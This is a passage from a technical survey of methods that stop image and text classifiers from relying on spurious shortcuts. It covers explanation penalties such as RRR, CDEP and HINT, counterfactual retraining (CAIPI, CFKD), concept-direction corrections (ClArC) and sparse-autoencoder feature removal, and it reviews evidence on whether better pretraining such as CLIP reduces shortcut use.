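Ross and colleagues tested the method on Decoy MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. The shade of the square indicates the digit in the training set but is random in the test set. A small network reached 99.6% accuracy on the training images but only 55% on the test images. With a mask over the square in every training image, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the same as for a network trained and tested on ordinary digits.

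RRR penalises irrelevant regions instead of rewarding relevant ones because nobody knows how large the gradient on a relevant pixel should be. The penalty is also gradual, so it tolerates imprecise masks, unlike deleting the marked pixels.

Validation accuracy is a poor guide for choosing $\lambda$ when the validation data contain the same shortcut. Ross and colleagues instead recommend increasing $\lambda$ until the prediction and explanation terms are about equally large. In their tests, setting $\lambda$ wrong by a factor of ten made little difference, but a much larger $\lambda$ reduced the network's accuracy to chance. This rule needs no group labels, unlike model selection for most of the reweighting methods.

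### Changing the explainer

Three later methods keep the penalty but compute the explanation differently. *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020) applies the penalty to the last convolutional layer, which GradCAM uses. This method, *RRR-G*, penalises the use of whole image regions instead of single pixels, but it works only with convolutional networks.

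*Right for Better Reasons* (RBR) uses influence functions, which estimate how the trained model would change if a training example changed slightly. RBR multiplies this estimate by the input gradient and penalises the product in the masked area. This requires second derivatives of the loss, and in tests by Friedrich and colleagues, RBR was at least ten times slower than standard training.

*Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) introduced *contextual decomposition explanation penalization* (CDEP). It splits the model's score, layer by layer, into a part $\beta$ that comes from a chosen group of pixels and a part $\gamma$ that comes from everything else. The penalty is the difference between $\beta$ and the importance the person assigned to the group (zero for an irrelevant patch). In the two-input linear classifier, $\beta$ for the shortcut feature would be its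 contribution to the score, $w_2x_2$, whereas the gradient $w_2$ shows how the score would respond to a small change in $x_2$. CDEP can also assign an importance to combinations of pixels, and it needs much less memory than RRR.

Rieger and colleagues used CDEP on 21,654 photographs of skin lesions. About half of the benign lesions had a coloured patch next to them, but none of the malignant ones did. A program, rather than a person, made the masks by dividing each photograph into segments and marking those whose colour was far from a typical light skin tone. On test images without patches, the AUC was 0.87 with standard training and 0.89 with CDEP. RRR reached only 0.75, although memory limits prevented the researchers from tuning it properly.

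Leaving the photographs with patches out of the training set gave an AUC of 0.88. CDEP did only slightly better than this much simpler remedy, at least on a dataset that still had thousands of benign images without patches.

### Rewarding the right reasons

In *Taking a HINT*, Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019) introduce Human Importance-aware Network Tuning (HINT), a method in which people mark what the model should use. The researchers developed it for models that answer questions about photographs. Such a model may answer "yellow" to any question about the colour of bananas, even when the bananas in the picture are green.

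HINT's human feedback came from an earlier project in which people saw a question with a blurred picture and sharpened parts of the picture until they could answer. This gave importance maps for about 6% of the training data. HINT compares how people and the network rank the regions of a picture by importance. Suppose people rank a baseball bat above the crowd, but the network gives the bat a score of 0.2 and the crowd 0.5. The network has this pair in the wrong order, so HINT adds the difference, 0.3, to the loss.

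Selvaraju and colleagues tested HINT on a benchmark where the common answers in the test set differ from those in the training set. Accuracy rose by seven percentage points to 46.7%. The best earlier method on the same architecture reached 41.2% without using human importance maps, so part of the difference may come from that extra information.

The HINT paper also tested training the network's attention weights, which determine how much each image region contributes to later layers, to match the human maps. This did little to reduce reliance on the wording of the question, because the later layers could still ignore the picture. HINT avoids this problem by using the gradient of the final answer.

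Rewarding the right region doesn't necessarily remove the shortcut. In the two-input classifier, rewarding a large $w_1$ doesn't limit $w_2$. The method also requires people to know the right reasons, and Schramowski and colleagues point out that even scientists often don't.

### Turning corrections into training examples

*CAIPI*, Teso and Kersting's method, changes the training data rather than the loss. It uses LIME to explain a prediction, and a person marks the parts of the explanation that the model wrongly treats as relevant. For each marked part, the program adds $c$ copies of the example to the training set, with the same label and only that part changed. It can replace the part with random values, some other value, or the corresponding part of another training example of the same class.

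These copies are label-preserving edits like those discussed earlier, except that the person finds the feature to edit by looking at the model's explanations. If the replacement part comes from another example of the same class, it may bring the shortcut back, as same-class backgrounds would on Waterbirds.

In the two-input example, a person who marks the second input of (1, 3) might produce the copy (1, −3), also with label 1. Such an exception changes the max-margin weights to (1, 0), so one correction removes the shortcut completely. More generally, when several copies lie on the margin, they all have the same score, so the classifier can't use the direction in which they differ. A neural network trained by gradient descent may need many more corrections, for the reasons given earlier.

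Teso and Kersting tested this on photographs of clothes with the same kind of misleading squares as Decoy MNIST. Test accuracy was 48.2% without corrections, 82.1% with one altered copy of every training image, and 85.8% with five. The RRR penalty gave 85.3%. The corrections were simulated using the known positions of the squares.

An earlier version of the paper, *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (Teso and Kersting, 2018), shows that the effect of corrections also depends on the classifier. On the 5 by 5 pictures, corrections had little effect on a linear classifier that tends to spread its weight over many features. They worked well on one that tends to put large weights on a few features, probably because each of the two rules involves only a few pixels.

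### The plant-disease study

The strongest early evidence for XIL comes from a dataset with no deliberately planted shortcut. Schramowski and colleagues wanted to detect a fungal disease, Cercospora leaf spot, in sugar beet. They cut discs from healthy and infected leaves, placed them on agar (a nutrient gel) and photographed them on five consecutive days. Their hyperspectral camera recorded many narrow bands of light, including some that people can't see. The dataset had 504 samples from healthy plants and 1,906 from infected ones. About half of the infected samples had visible spots.

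A convolutional network reached 99% *balanced accuracy* (the average of its accuracy on the two classes), which was suspiciously high for such a hard task. GradCAM maps showed that the network used the leaf to recognise healthy samples but mostly used the agar under the leaf to recognise infected ones, even when the leaf had visible spots. Measurements confirmed that the agar under infected leaves reflected light differently.

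A plant biologist judged from the explanations that the background was always a wrong reason. The researchers then simulated the rest of the interaction by masking everything except the leaf in each training image, and retrained the network with RRR-G. The new maps stayed on the leaf and often highlighted the disease spots.

To find out whether the network had really stopped relying on the agar, they replaced the background in the test images with a uniform average. The table gives balanced accuracy over five runs with different splits of the data:

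| Test images | Standard training | With corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99% | 95% |
| Background replaced by the average background | 81% | 87% |
| Background replaced by the average of whole images | 50% | 82% |

With the last type of background, the standard network did no better than guessing, while the corrected one still classified most samples correctly. This is better evidence than the maps, because the corrections trained the network to produce such maps but didn't train it on the edited images.

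The size of the benefit is uncertain, since the gain was 6 points with one replacement and 32 with the other. A uniform background also looks unlike anything in the training data, so some of the errors may come from the unfamiliar background and not from the missing shortcut. The corrected network's accuracy dropped by 8 to 13 points on the edited images, so it may still have used the agar to some extent.

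The correction was less successful on ordinary colour versions of the same images. Accuracy fell from 89% to 87%, and the network still used the background in some runs, even though the researchers tried values of $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 1,000. The hyperspectral images contain information about the disease outside the visible range, so a network that can't use the agar has something else to learn from. In the colour images, the leaf may not have contained enough evidence to replace the shortcut.

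The researchers also applied RRR to the horse photographs with a source tag in the corner, the best-known case from Lapuschkin and colleagues. After the correction, the maps shown as examples no longer highlighted the tag, and test accuracy on five categories fell from 78% to 73%. Some loss is expected if the horse photographs in the test set also have the tag.

Since the masks covered the whole background, the researchers could also have blanked out the agar before training. The explanations were most useful for showing that the agar was a problem. Schramowski and colleagues argue that this is an advantage of XIL over preprocessing, because a person can examine what the model has learned without knowing in advance what to remove.

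### A recent comparison on gender classification

Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues (2026), in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification*, compared CAIPI, RRR and a hybrid that trains on CAIPI's altered copies with the RRR penalty. They used EfficientNet-B0, a common image network, and 1,830 photographs that each showed one person, half labelled male and half female. Instead of collecting human feedback, they used existing outlines of the people and marked everything outside the outline as irrelevant. In each round, the program selected five photographs, either ones that the network classified with low confidence or ones that it classified correctly with over 90% confidence. For CAIPI and the hybrid, the program made one, three or five copies of each selected photograph and distorted the backgrounds of the copies.

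The table shows standard training and some of the settings that used GradCAM. Overlap measures how well the highlighted area matches the person's outline, from 0 to 1.

| Method | Share of attribution on background | Overlap with person | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 74% | 0.32 | 74.6% |
| CAIPI, unsure, one copy | 70% | 0.34 | 75.4% |
| CAIPI, confident, five copies | 58% | 0.50 | 66.1% |
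| RRR, confident | 67% | 0.33 | 71.1% |
| Hybrid, confident, one copy | 51% | 0.49 | 73.3% |

The hybrid moved the most attribution away from the background, and RRR alone had a smaller effect. Photographs classified with high confidence usually gave better results than those classified with low confidence, as one would expect if shortcuts produce high-confidence predictions. With five copies, for example, CAIPI's overlap was 0.50 for high-confidence photographs and 0.23 for low-confidence ones.

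Satriani and colleagues give only weak evidence for their conclusion that XIL can make gender classifiers fairer. Women accounted for 53.8% of the errors with standard training and 52.0% with the CAIPI setting that had the highest overlap. That setting also produced more errors overall, so the number of misclassified women rose from about 14 to about 18 per 100 test images. Only two of the 22 settings were more accurate than standard training, both by less than one percentage point. Chance could easily produce a difference that small on a test set of 257 photographs.

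The outlines also include clothing, which the researchers list among the stereotypes they want to address. The masks therefore mark clothing as relevant, so none of the three methods would be expected to reduce the network's reliance on it. The study also had no test images that broke the link between background and gender, so it can't show how much the background affected the predictions, whereas the plant study could show this for agar.

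### What each method asks of the person

The methods differ in what the person has to mark:

| Method | What the person marks | Explainer | How the feedback enters training |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRR | Irrelevant regions | Input gradients | Penalty |
| RRR-G | Irrelevant regions | GradCAM | Penalty |
| RBR | Irrelevant regions | Influence functions | Penalty |
| CDEP | Groups of pixels and the importance each should have | Contextual decomposition | Penalty |
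| HINT | Relevant regions | GradCAM or another gradient method | Reward |
| CAIPI | Parts that the explanation wrongly shows as relevant | Any, usually LIME | New training examples |

CAIPI also requires someone to decide how to replace the marked part. All six methods assume that the explainer correctly describes what the model relies on, an assumption that researchers dispute.

Marking thousands of images by hand would take a long time, but marking a few may be enough. On the 5 by 5 pictures, Ross and colleagues needed about 1,000 masks, or 5% of the dataset, to make the network switch rules. When they included masked examples in every training step, 50 were enough. They also propose a method that needs no hand-made masks. They train one network, mask whatever it relied on most, train another, and repeat several times. An expert then only has to choose the network with the best explanations.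 On Decoy MNIST, the second network already recovered normal accuracy.

Most of these studies simulated the person, so they provide little evidence of how well real people give feedback. Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, tested this with 713 participants. For each blurred photograph, participants had six seconds to confirm or move a box that supposedly showed where a classifier had found a face. Their feedback was generally satisfactory, and it made little difference whether the wrong boxes came early or late. However, the study used no real classifier, and finding a face is much easier than judging whether agar is relevant to a plant disease.

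Teso and Kersting warn that explanations from a barely trained model can be so poor that they confuse people, and suggest showing them only after some initial training. They also suggest giving less weight to corrections from non-experts.

Masks work best when the shortcut feature, such as a lake, a tag or a dish of agar, occupies its own region of the image. They can't separate the colour of a digit from its shape, because both occupy the same pixels. For coloured digits, Rieger and colleagues used CDEP to set the importance of each individual pixel to zero, so that the network could use only combinations of pixels. This correction is a general rule about what kind of evidence the network may use, rather than a mark on part of an image.

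## Correcting concepts inside the network

When no mask can isolate a shortcut feature, other methods correct the network's internal representation or train it on whole altered images. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) describes one such case. A classifier has to tell two stages of follicle apart in microscope images of rat ovaries. The stage depends on the layers of cells around the egg, but follicles also grow as they develop, so a rule that uses only size is right for 1,235 of the 1,507 images, or 82%. Nobody can mark the size as irrelevant without also marking the cells.

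A colour cast and a person's gender in a portrait pose the same problem. Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, showed this with X-rays of children's hands, where the task is to estimate bone age. They brightened some of the training images in one age class. A VGG-16 image network then reached 78.8% accuracy on ordinary test images, but 49.8% when every test image was brightened. A mask for brightness has to cover the whole image, and the RRR penalty with such masks left both figures unchanged. Correcting the network's internal representation raised accuracy on the brightened images to 77.7% and left accuracy on the ordinary images at 78.8%.

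### Concept directions

To correct a representation, we first have to find the shortcut in it. We split the network at one of its later layers. The part before the split turns an image $x$ into a list of activations $a(x)$, and the part after it, the *head* $\tilde f$, turns the activations into a prediction. A *concept direction* (or concept activation vector, CAV) is a vector $v$ in activation space that separates examples with a concept from examples without it. To find one, we need a yes-or-no label for each image in a sample, rather than a mask.

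A common way to get the direction is to train a linear classifier to separate the two sets and use its weights, but these can point the wrong way. Suppose the first activation is the concept (0 or 1) plus some noise, and the second is the same noise alone. The best classifier subtracts the second from the first to cancel the noise, so its weights are proportional to (1, −1). But adding the concept to an image changes only the first activation, so the true direction is (1, 0).

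In this example, subtracting the average activations without the concept from the average with it gives (1, 0). Dreyer and colleagues use an equivalent formula, based on the covariance between activations and concept labels. To check it, they added artificial shortcut features to images and measured how the activations of VGG-16 changed. They then compared the estimated direction with the average change using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at a right angle. The similarity was over 0.9 with their formula and under 0.6 with linear classifiers.

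The two sets should also come from the same class, as *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* points out. In the Waterbirds training set, 85% of the images with water show waterbirds, compared with 2% of the images with land. A direction computed from all the images would therefore capture waterbirds as well as water. Comparing the 1,057 waterbirds on water with the 56 on land avoids this, but it is possible only because the training set includes those 56 exceptions.

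### Projecting the direction out

*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) introduced *class artifact compensation* (ClArC), a family of corrections that use concept directions. Its projective version, *P-ClArC*, inserts one extra step between the early layers and the head:

$$h(a) = a - v\,v^\top\!\left(a-\bar a^{-}\right)$$

Here $v$ has length 1 and $\bar a^{-}$ is the average activation of examples without the shortcut feature. Without any retraining, the step moves every image's activation to the same position along $v$, so the head can no longer use differences in that direction.

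The result depends heavily on how accurately the direction is estimated. Take a linear head with two activations, the core feature and the shortcut feature, and the weights (1, 3) from the earlier max-margin example. Let $\bar a^{-}$ be zero. Projecting out $v$ changes the head's effective weights from $w$ to $w-(w\cdot v)\,v$. With the exact direction, (0, 1), the weights become (1, 0), so the head uses only the core feature. If the estimate is instead (0.6, 0.8), which has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the true direction, the weights become (−0.8, 0.6). An image with a core value of 1 and no shortcut feature then scores −0.8 instead of its original 1, so the correction makes a right prediction wrong.

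P-ClArC therefore assumes that the shortcut feature lies along a single direction and that everything else the network represents is at right angles to it. Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive Model Correction*, tested the second assumption on photographs of skin lesions, some with bright reflections from the lamp. If the assumption held, photographs without reflections would all have the same value along the reflection direction. Their values varied considerably, and were high for photographs with pale skin or white patches, which may matter for the diagnosis.

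Their remedy, *R-ClArC*, applies the projection only under certain conditions. One version requires both that the network predicts a class linked to the shortcut feature and that a separate detector finds the feature in the image. The class condition also helps where a concept is a shortcut for one class and a core feature of another. If a network recognises horses by the striped hurdles they jump over, for example, removing stripes everywhere would make it worse at recognising zebras. The table gives accuracy on lesion photographs without any of three known shortcut features (plasters, skin markings and reflections):

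| Network | No correction | P-ClArC | R-ClArC, both conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.3% | 61.0% | 83.0% |
| VGG-16 | 79.5% | 63.8% | 79.2% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 85.3% | 51.5% | 84.4% |

R-ClArC prevents most of the damage, partly because it corrects less. In another test, Bareeva and colleagues added a green box to some training pictures of artificial birds and switched their labels, so that the box predicted the wrong class. R-ClArC with both conditions left VGG-16's accuracy on test pictures with the box unchanged at 27.3%, although the share of attribution on the box fell from 22.7% to 11.3%. When the conditions are met, R-ClArC applies the same projection as P-ClArC, so it can still remove useful features from the images it corrects.

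### Penalising sensitivity to the direction

*RR-ClArC*, the method of Dreyer and colleagues, leaves the activations alone and retrains the head with an extra penalty:

$$L = L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda\left(\nabla_{a}\tilde f(a(x))\cdot v\right)^2$$

The term in brackets measures how much the output would change if the activations moved slightly along $v$. For a linear head the gradient is $w$, so the penalty is $\lambda(w\cdot v)^2$. With $v = (0, 1)$, this is $\lambda w_2^2$, the same as the RRR penalty in the earlier two-input example, which used a mask instead of a direction.

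The layers before the cut have to stay frozen. Otherwise, training could move the shortcut feature to a different direction, where the penalty wouldn't apply.

For a network with many classes, the penalty can apply to the output for only one class. Dreyer and colleagues put timestamps on photographs of tench, a kind of fish, and corrected only the "tench" output. This preserved accuracy on related classes such as "digital clock", whereas P-ClArC reduced it because it removes the direction for every class.

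With retraining, the head can learn to use other evidence. In one test, the shortcut feature was a hidden message in the least significant bits of the pixel values, which people can hardly see. P-ClArC lowered EfficientNet-B0's accuracy on clean lesion photographs from 84.2% to 19.7%, while RR-ClArC lowered it only to 78.7%. On photographs with the message, RR-ClArC raised accuracy from 62.9% to 75.6%, while P-ClArC lowered it to 29.6%.

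But a bad direction still does harm after retraining. If all the training inputs have the form $(y, 3y)$ and the estimated direction is (0.6, 0.8), a very strong penalty produces the weights (−0.8, 0.6) again. In the experiments, raising $\lambda$ improved accuracy on images with the shortcut feature up to a point and then reduced overall accuracy. RR-ClArC also worked best with the directions that most closely matched the measured change in activations. Its assumption is weaker than P-ClArC's because the head can adapt to some overlap between concepts, but it still needs one direction that captures most of the shortcut feature.

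### Correcting whole altered images

*Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (2023) introduced *Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (CFKD), which needs no concept labels and no direction. Bender and colleagues developed it further. For example, a classifier might be trained to recognise smiles in portraits where most of the smiling people have a bold copyright tag in the corner of the picture and most of the others have a faint one.

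1. A generator takes a portrait of a smiling person and changes it as little as possible until the classifier's prediction flips to "not smiling". The altered image is called a *counterfactual*.
2. A teacher, ideally a person who knows the subject, compares the two images and decides whether the true label has changed.
3. If the mouth has changed, the flip is *true*, because the classifier responded to the core feature. If only the tag has faded, the flip is *false*. The altered portrait then joins the training set with its original label, "smiling".
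4. The classifier trains again on the enlarged set.
5. The generator alters validation images in the same way, and the share of true flips among them is the *feedback accuracy*. The cycle repeats, and the version with the highest feedback accuracy wins.

(Accounts differ on what happens to true flips. The 2025 paper's text adds them to the training set under their new label, while its algorithm adds only false flips. The reproducibility study discards true flips because they mostly land in groups that are already large.)

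Feedback accuracy needs no group labels, and unlike ordinary validation accuracy, it doesn't reward the shortcut.

CFKD can work even when the minority groups are empty, because it creates their members. In the two-feature example where every input is $(y, 3y)$, the classifier has the weights (1, 3). Starting from the input (1, 3), CFKD lowers only the shortcut feature until the prediction flips. At (1, −0.4) the score is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, but the teacher sees that the label is still 1. The altered input joins the training set and adds the condition $w_1-0.4w_2\ge 1$. Together with $w_1+3w_2\ge1$, this makes (1, 0) the shortest solution, which ignores the shortcut. In this situation, reweighting has no minority examples to weight, and ClArC has none from which to compute a direction.

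Bender and colleagues report that CFKD remained effective with a perfect correlation on two datasets. One had the copyright tags. The other had small squares, with the brightness of the square as the core feature and the brightness of the background as the shortcut. In both datasets, the two features are in different parts of the image. Generating a big follicle with a single layer of cells may be harder if the generator's training data contained none.

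How well CFKD works depends heavily on the generator. If the generator changes the smile and the tag together, the teacher sees a true flip and the classifier learns nothing about the tag. The table shows average-group accuracy after CFKD with each of four generators, using 1,000 training images with a strong spurious correlation. In the tumour task, the shortcut is the look of slides from a particular hospital.

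| Task | No correction | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 51.1% | 51.1% | 51.1% | 88.1% | 94.5% |
| Smiles | 51.4% | 79.4% | 62.1% | 60.6% | 79.6% |
| Tumours | 55.3% | 55.3% | 48.4% | 50.8% | 78.7% |

All four keep the altered images realistic by using a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. Only SCE, which Bender and colleagues designed themselves, helped on all three tasks. It tries to change one feature at a time, and when making several counterfactuals from one image, it blocks changes it has already used. CFKD thus assumes that a generator can change the shortcut feature while leaving the core feature recognisable. It doesn't matter how the network encodes either feature.

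The teacher matters as much, because the classifier's accuracy dropped to chance when a random teacher labelled the altered images. The gains therefore don't come from the extra images alone. A human teacher worked on the squares, but most of the experiments used an "oracle", a second network trained on data without the planted spurious correlation. Anyone with such data could simply train the classifier on them. CFKD also improved classifiers when there was no planted correlation. Bender and colleagues take this as a sign that it removes other, unknown shortcuts, but the oracle may simply have passed on what it learned from its additional data.

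### Judging the features of a language model

In ClArC, someone has to name the shortcut before computing its direction. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) reverses this order by first breaking a language model's activations into thousands of directions and then asking a person which ones are irrelevant to the task.

The tool for this is a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small network that learns to rewrite each activation vector $a$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

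$$a = \sum_i f_i(a)\,v_i + b + \varepsilon(a)$$

Each $v_i$ is a dictionary direction, called a feature in this literature, and $f_i(a)$ is its strength, which is zero for most $i$. The vector $b$ is constant, and $\varepsilon(a)$ is the part of $a$ that the dictionary misses. Many directions correspond to a recognisable concept, such as female pronouns, which a person can identify by reading the texts in which the direction is active.

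The test task was to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training data, gender predicted the profession perfectly, so there were no exceptions. The classifier was a linear layer on top of Pythia-70M, a small language model. The correction, called *SHIFT*, has four steps:

1. Estimate how much the classifier's output would change if each SAE feature were zero, and list the features with the largest effects.
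2. Have a person inspect each feature on the list and judge whether it is relevant to the profession.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero whenever the model runs.
4. Optionally, train the classifier again on the same biographies with those features still at zero.

Marks and colleagues removed 55 features and tested the resulting classifier on biographies in which gender and profession were unrelated. Agreement with gender is the share of predictions that match the person's gender, so 50% means the predictions are unrelated to gender.

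| Classifier | Accuracy | Agreement with gender | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

With retraining, SHIFT nearly matched a classifier trained on balanced data. Retraining on the biased biographies helps because most of the information about gender is gone, so only evidence about the profession can still lower the loss. Removing individual neurons instead of SAE features raised worst-group accuracy only to 41.5%, which suggests that SAE features separate gender from profession better than neurons do.

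SHIFT assumes that the dictionary captures nearly all of the shortcut, in separate features that a person can recognise. The part of the activations that the dictionary misses, $\varepsilon(a)$, accounted for 1% to 15% of their variance, and nobody inspects it.

A later post on the Alignment Forum, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, argues that the biographies are too easy a test. Ten of the 55 features come from the very start of the model, where it represents individual words without context. Removing only those ten gave a worst-group accuracy of 72.3%, compared with 58.5% for removing only the other 45. A simpler method, training a classifier on an early layer of the same model after deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the training texts, reached 93.7% accuracy overall and 89.2% on the worst group, as good as SHIFT with retraining.

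Particular words mark gender in these texts, so it can be masked with a list of words. The experiment still shows that a person can identify a shortcut even when the data contains no exceptions to it, but it doesn't show that SHIFT can remove a shortcut spread through a whole text. The post doesn't reject the method, and it mentions promising results from 2025 on more complex datasets, though still in fairly artificial settings.

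### Editing a direction and looking at the image

Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, use concept directions to alter images. They take the representation that a large pretrained network computes for an image, move it along one direction, and use a diffusion model to generate an image from the result. The direction can come from concept labels or from an SAE. On the squares, the method produced about 48 altered images per second, compared with 0.02 for SCE. The teacher can also judge each direction once, from a page of before-and-after pairs, instead of judging every image.

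The same study compared projection with CFKD on the same linear classifier. It measured *gain*, the share of the remaining error in average-group accuracy that a correction removes. Projecting out the shortcut direction and retraining the classifier gave a gain of 53% on the squares and 23% on hair colour in CelebA, where gender is the shortcut feature. CFKD gave gains of 85% and 71%. Bender and colleagues explain that a large network encodes a concept redundantly in several directions, so the classifier can still use the others after one is removed. Altering the image, as CFKD does, changes the concept wherever the network encodes it. The figures come from single runs, but they are consistent with the problems P-ClArC had elsewhere.

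Judging whole directions works less well when the directions aren't clean. With a ResNet-18 classifier, one judgement per direction did as well as one per image on the squares (80% and 79%), but on hair colour the gain fell from 33% to 21%.

Ordinary photographs are even harder. For a classifier that tells freight cars from passenger cars, the method selected an SAE feature automatically labelled "tracks". The altered images showed that the feature represented a view down a receding railway line, and many edits redrew the whole scene instead of adding rails. In a second task, telling fireboats from lifeboats, a feature labelled "hertfordshire" seemed important because 309 edits along it flipped the prediction of a linear approximation of the classifier. But only four of those edits both flipped the real classifier's prediction and changed the feature as intended once the diffusion model had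 drawn the images.

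## Relying on better pretraining

Each remedy so far corrects a classifier for one task. If better pretraining made models rely less on shortcuts, every classifier built on them would benefit, and nobody would have to identify the shortcuts first.

### The case for pretraining

Broad data can break many accidental correlations. One farmer's photographs may show every cow on grass, but a collection of billions of captioned web pictures also includes cows on beaches, in barns and on milk cartons, and grass with sheep or footballers on it.

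Better features also make the core feature easier to read. In the earlier example of blurry photographs, the bird indicated the right label 90% of the time and the background 95%, so the most accurate rule followed the background. Suppose better pretraining raises the bird's accuracy to 99%. When the two disagree, the bird is now right about five times as often as the background (0.99 × 0.05 against 0.95 × 0.01). The most accurate rule then ignores the background, although the spurious correlation is as strong as before.

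Some pretrained models can classify pictures without training on the biased dataset. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained so that a picture's representation is close to that of its caption. For *zero-shot* classification, it compares a picture with texts such as "A photo of a cow" and picks the closest text. A zero-shot classifier can't learn the Waterbirds shortcut from Waterbirds, because it never trains on that dataset.

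Recent results on difficult photographs are strong. *DINOv3* (2025) pretrained a large image model without labels, then froze it and trained only a linear classifier on ImageNet. The model reached 88.4% on ordinary ImageNet pictures and 86.9% on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because an earlier network had misclassified them. *From What to How* (2025) found CLIP more robust to spurious visual correlations than linear classifiers, and larger versions of CLIP more robust than smaller ones. But CLIP did much worse when class names were ambiguous, such as "crane", or when the picture contained writing.

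### How much depends on the pretrained model

Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, separated the effects of the pretrained model and the mitigation method. They retrained the last layer on balanced data to measure how well a network's features represent the core feature.

The choice of mitigation method hardly affected the features. On Waterbirds, a ResNet-50 had a worst-group accuracy of 68.8% with standard training and 90.6% with Group DRO. Retraining the last layer changed these to 91.1% and 90.0%. Across six image and text datasets, no method improved on standard training by more than one or two points after last-layer retraining.

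The pretrained model mattered much more. The researchers trained 78 models each on Waterbirds and CelebA, and those with higher average accuracy also tended to have higher worst-group accuracy after last-layer retraining. ConvNeXt Large, a newer network pretrained on a version of ImageNet with about 22,000 categories, reached 88.9% accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds with standard training, close to what Group DRO achieved with a ResNet-50. Last-layer retraining raised ConvNeXt Large's worst-group accuracy to 97.2%.

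Part of this success is explained by the larger ImageNet, which includes many of the bird types in Waterbirds as categories. With a version of ConvNeXt Large that had never trained on Waterbirds, fitting only the last layer on balanced data gave 94.0%, and training the whole network on Waterbirds first added 0.3 points. A high score on Waterbirds may therefore show only that the pretraining data covered birds well.

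Better pretraining didn't remove the need for a remedy on CelebA. None of the 78 models exceeded 51% accuracy on the worst group before last-layer retraining, although the best reached 92.2% after it. The 51% is partly due to the training settings, since Idrissi and colleagues got 79.7% from standard training tuned for the worst group. But the pattern suggests that pretraining supplies good features without ensuring that the last layer gives them enough weight.

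The evidence for newer models is more scattered. Holstege and colleagues found much higher worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI with DeBERTa-v3 than with its predecessor, BERT, and attribute this to general improvements in the model. *SegDebias* (2025) describes a correction that segments the image at test time. The correction raised the worst-group accuracy of a large CLIP model on both Waterbirds and CelebA, so pretraining alone had not closed the gap there. Neither study tested as wide a range of pretrained models and methods as the 2022 comparison.

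### Animals on unusual backgrounds

The standard robustness tests may overestimate CLIP's robustness. Wang, Lin and colleagues point out in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (2024) that researchers built most of these tests around the failures of networks trained on ImageNet. CLIP trains on different data and could have different shortcuts that these tests miss.

They therefore built a test called CounterAnimal around CLIP's own failures. They collected wildlife photographs from the website iNaturalist, labelled the backgrounds by hand, and ran one small CLIP model on them. They kept the animals for which its accuracy varied by more than five percentage points between backgrounds. For each animal, the photographs with the best background became the easy group and those with the worst became the hard group. The test contains 45 kinds of animal and 13,100 photographs.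 The small model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow, for example, but 70.9% of those on grass.

The table gives zero-shot accuracy for other CLIP models and, in the last row, the accuracy of a network trained on ImageNet labels. ViT-B, ViT-L and ViT-bigG are image encoders of increasing size.

| Model | Pretraining data | Easy | Hard | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | LAION, 400 million pairs | 73.1% | 52.2% | 20.9 |
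| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | LAION, 2 billion pairs | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | LAION, 2 billion pairs | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 |
| CLIP, ViT-bigG/14 | LAION, 2 billion pairs | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | DataComp, 1 billion filtered pairs | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 |

Five times as much data from the same source made almost no difference, presumably because the extra images contained the same correlations. A larger encoder and more carefully filtered data both helped considerably. However, *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) found that larger CLIP models were generally less robust than smaller ones to common changes in an image. That study measured how far these changes move the representation, not whether a classifier uses a shortcut.

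The ImageNet network did better than a CLIP model with the same architecture, but the comparison is biased. CounterAnimal contains only cases where a CLIP model failed, just as ImageNet-A contains only cases where an ImageNet network failed. Each test therefore favours the kind of model that its makers didn't use to select the cases.

The background also probably does not cause the whole drop. The small CLIP model recognised 87.8% of vultures against the sky and 41.8% of those in trees. But a vulture in the sky is usually flying with its wings spread, while one in a tree is perched, so the bird looks different. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) isolated the object from its background, and the gaps of about 10 and 6 points for two of the stronger CLIP models hardly changed. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes the drops mainly to viewpoint, size and confusion between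 similar species. CounterAnimal therefore probably overstates how much these models rely on backgrounds.

### Traces of the camera

Broad data can also contain correlations that nobody sees. Cameras and image software leave faint traces in the pixels, such as those from JPEG compression. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) investigated whether pretrained image encoders use these traces because the traces correlate with what the pictures show. In a large web collection, for example, photographs of football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land.

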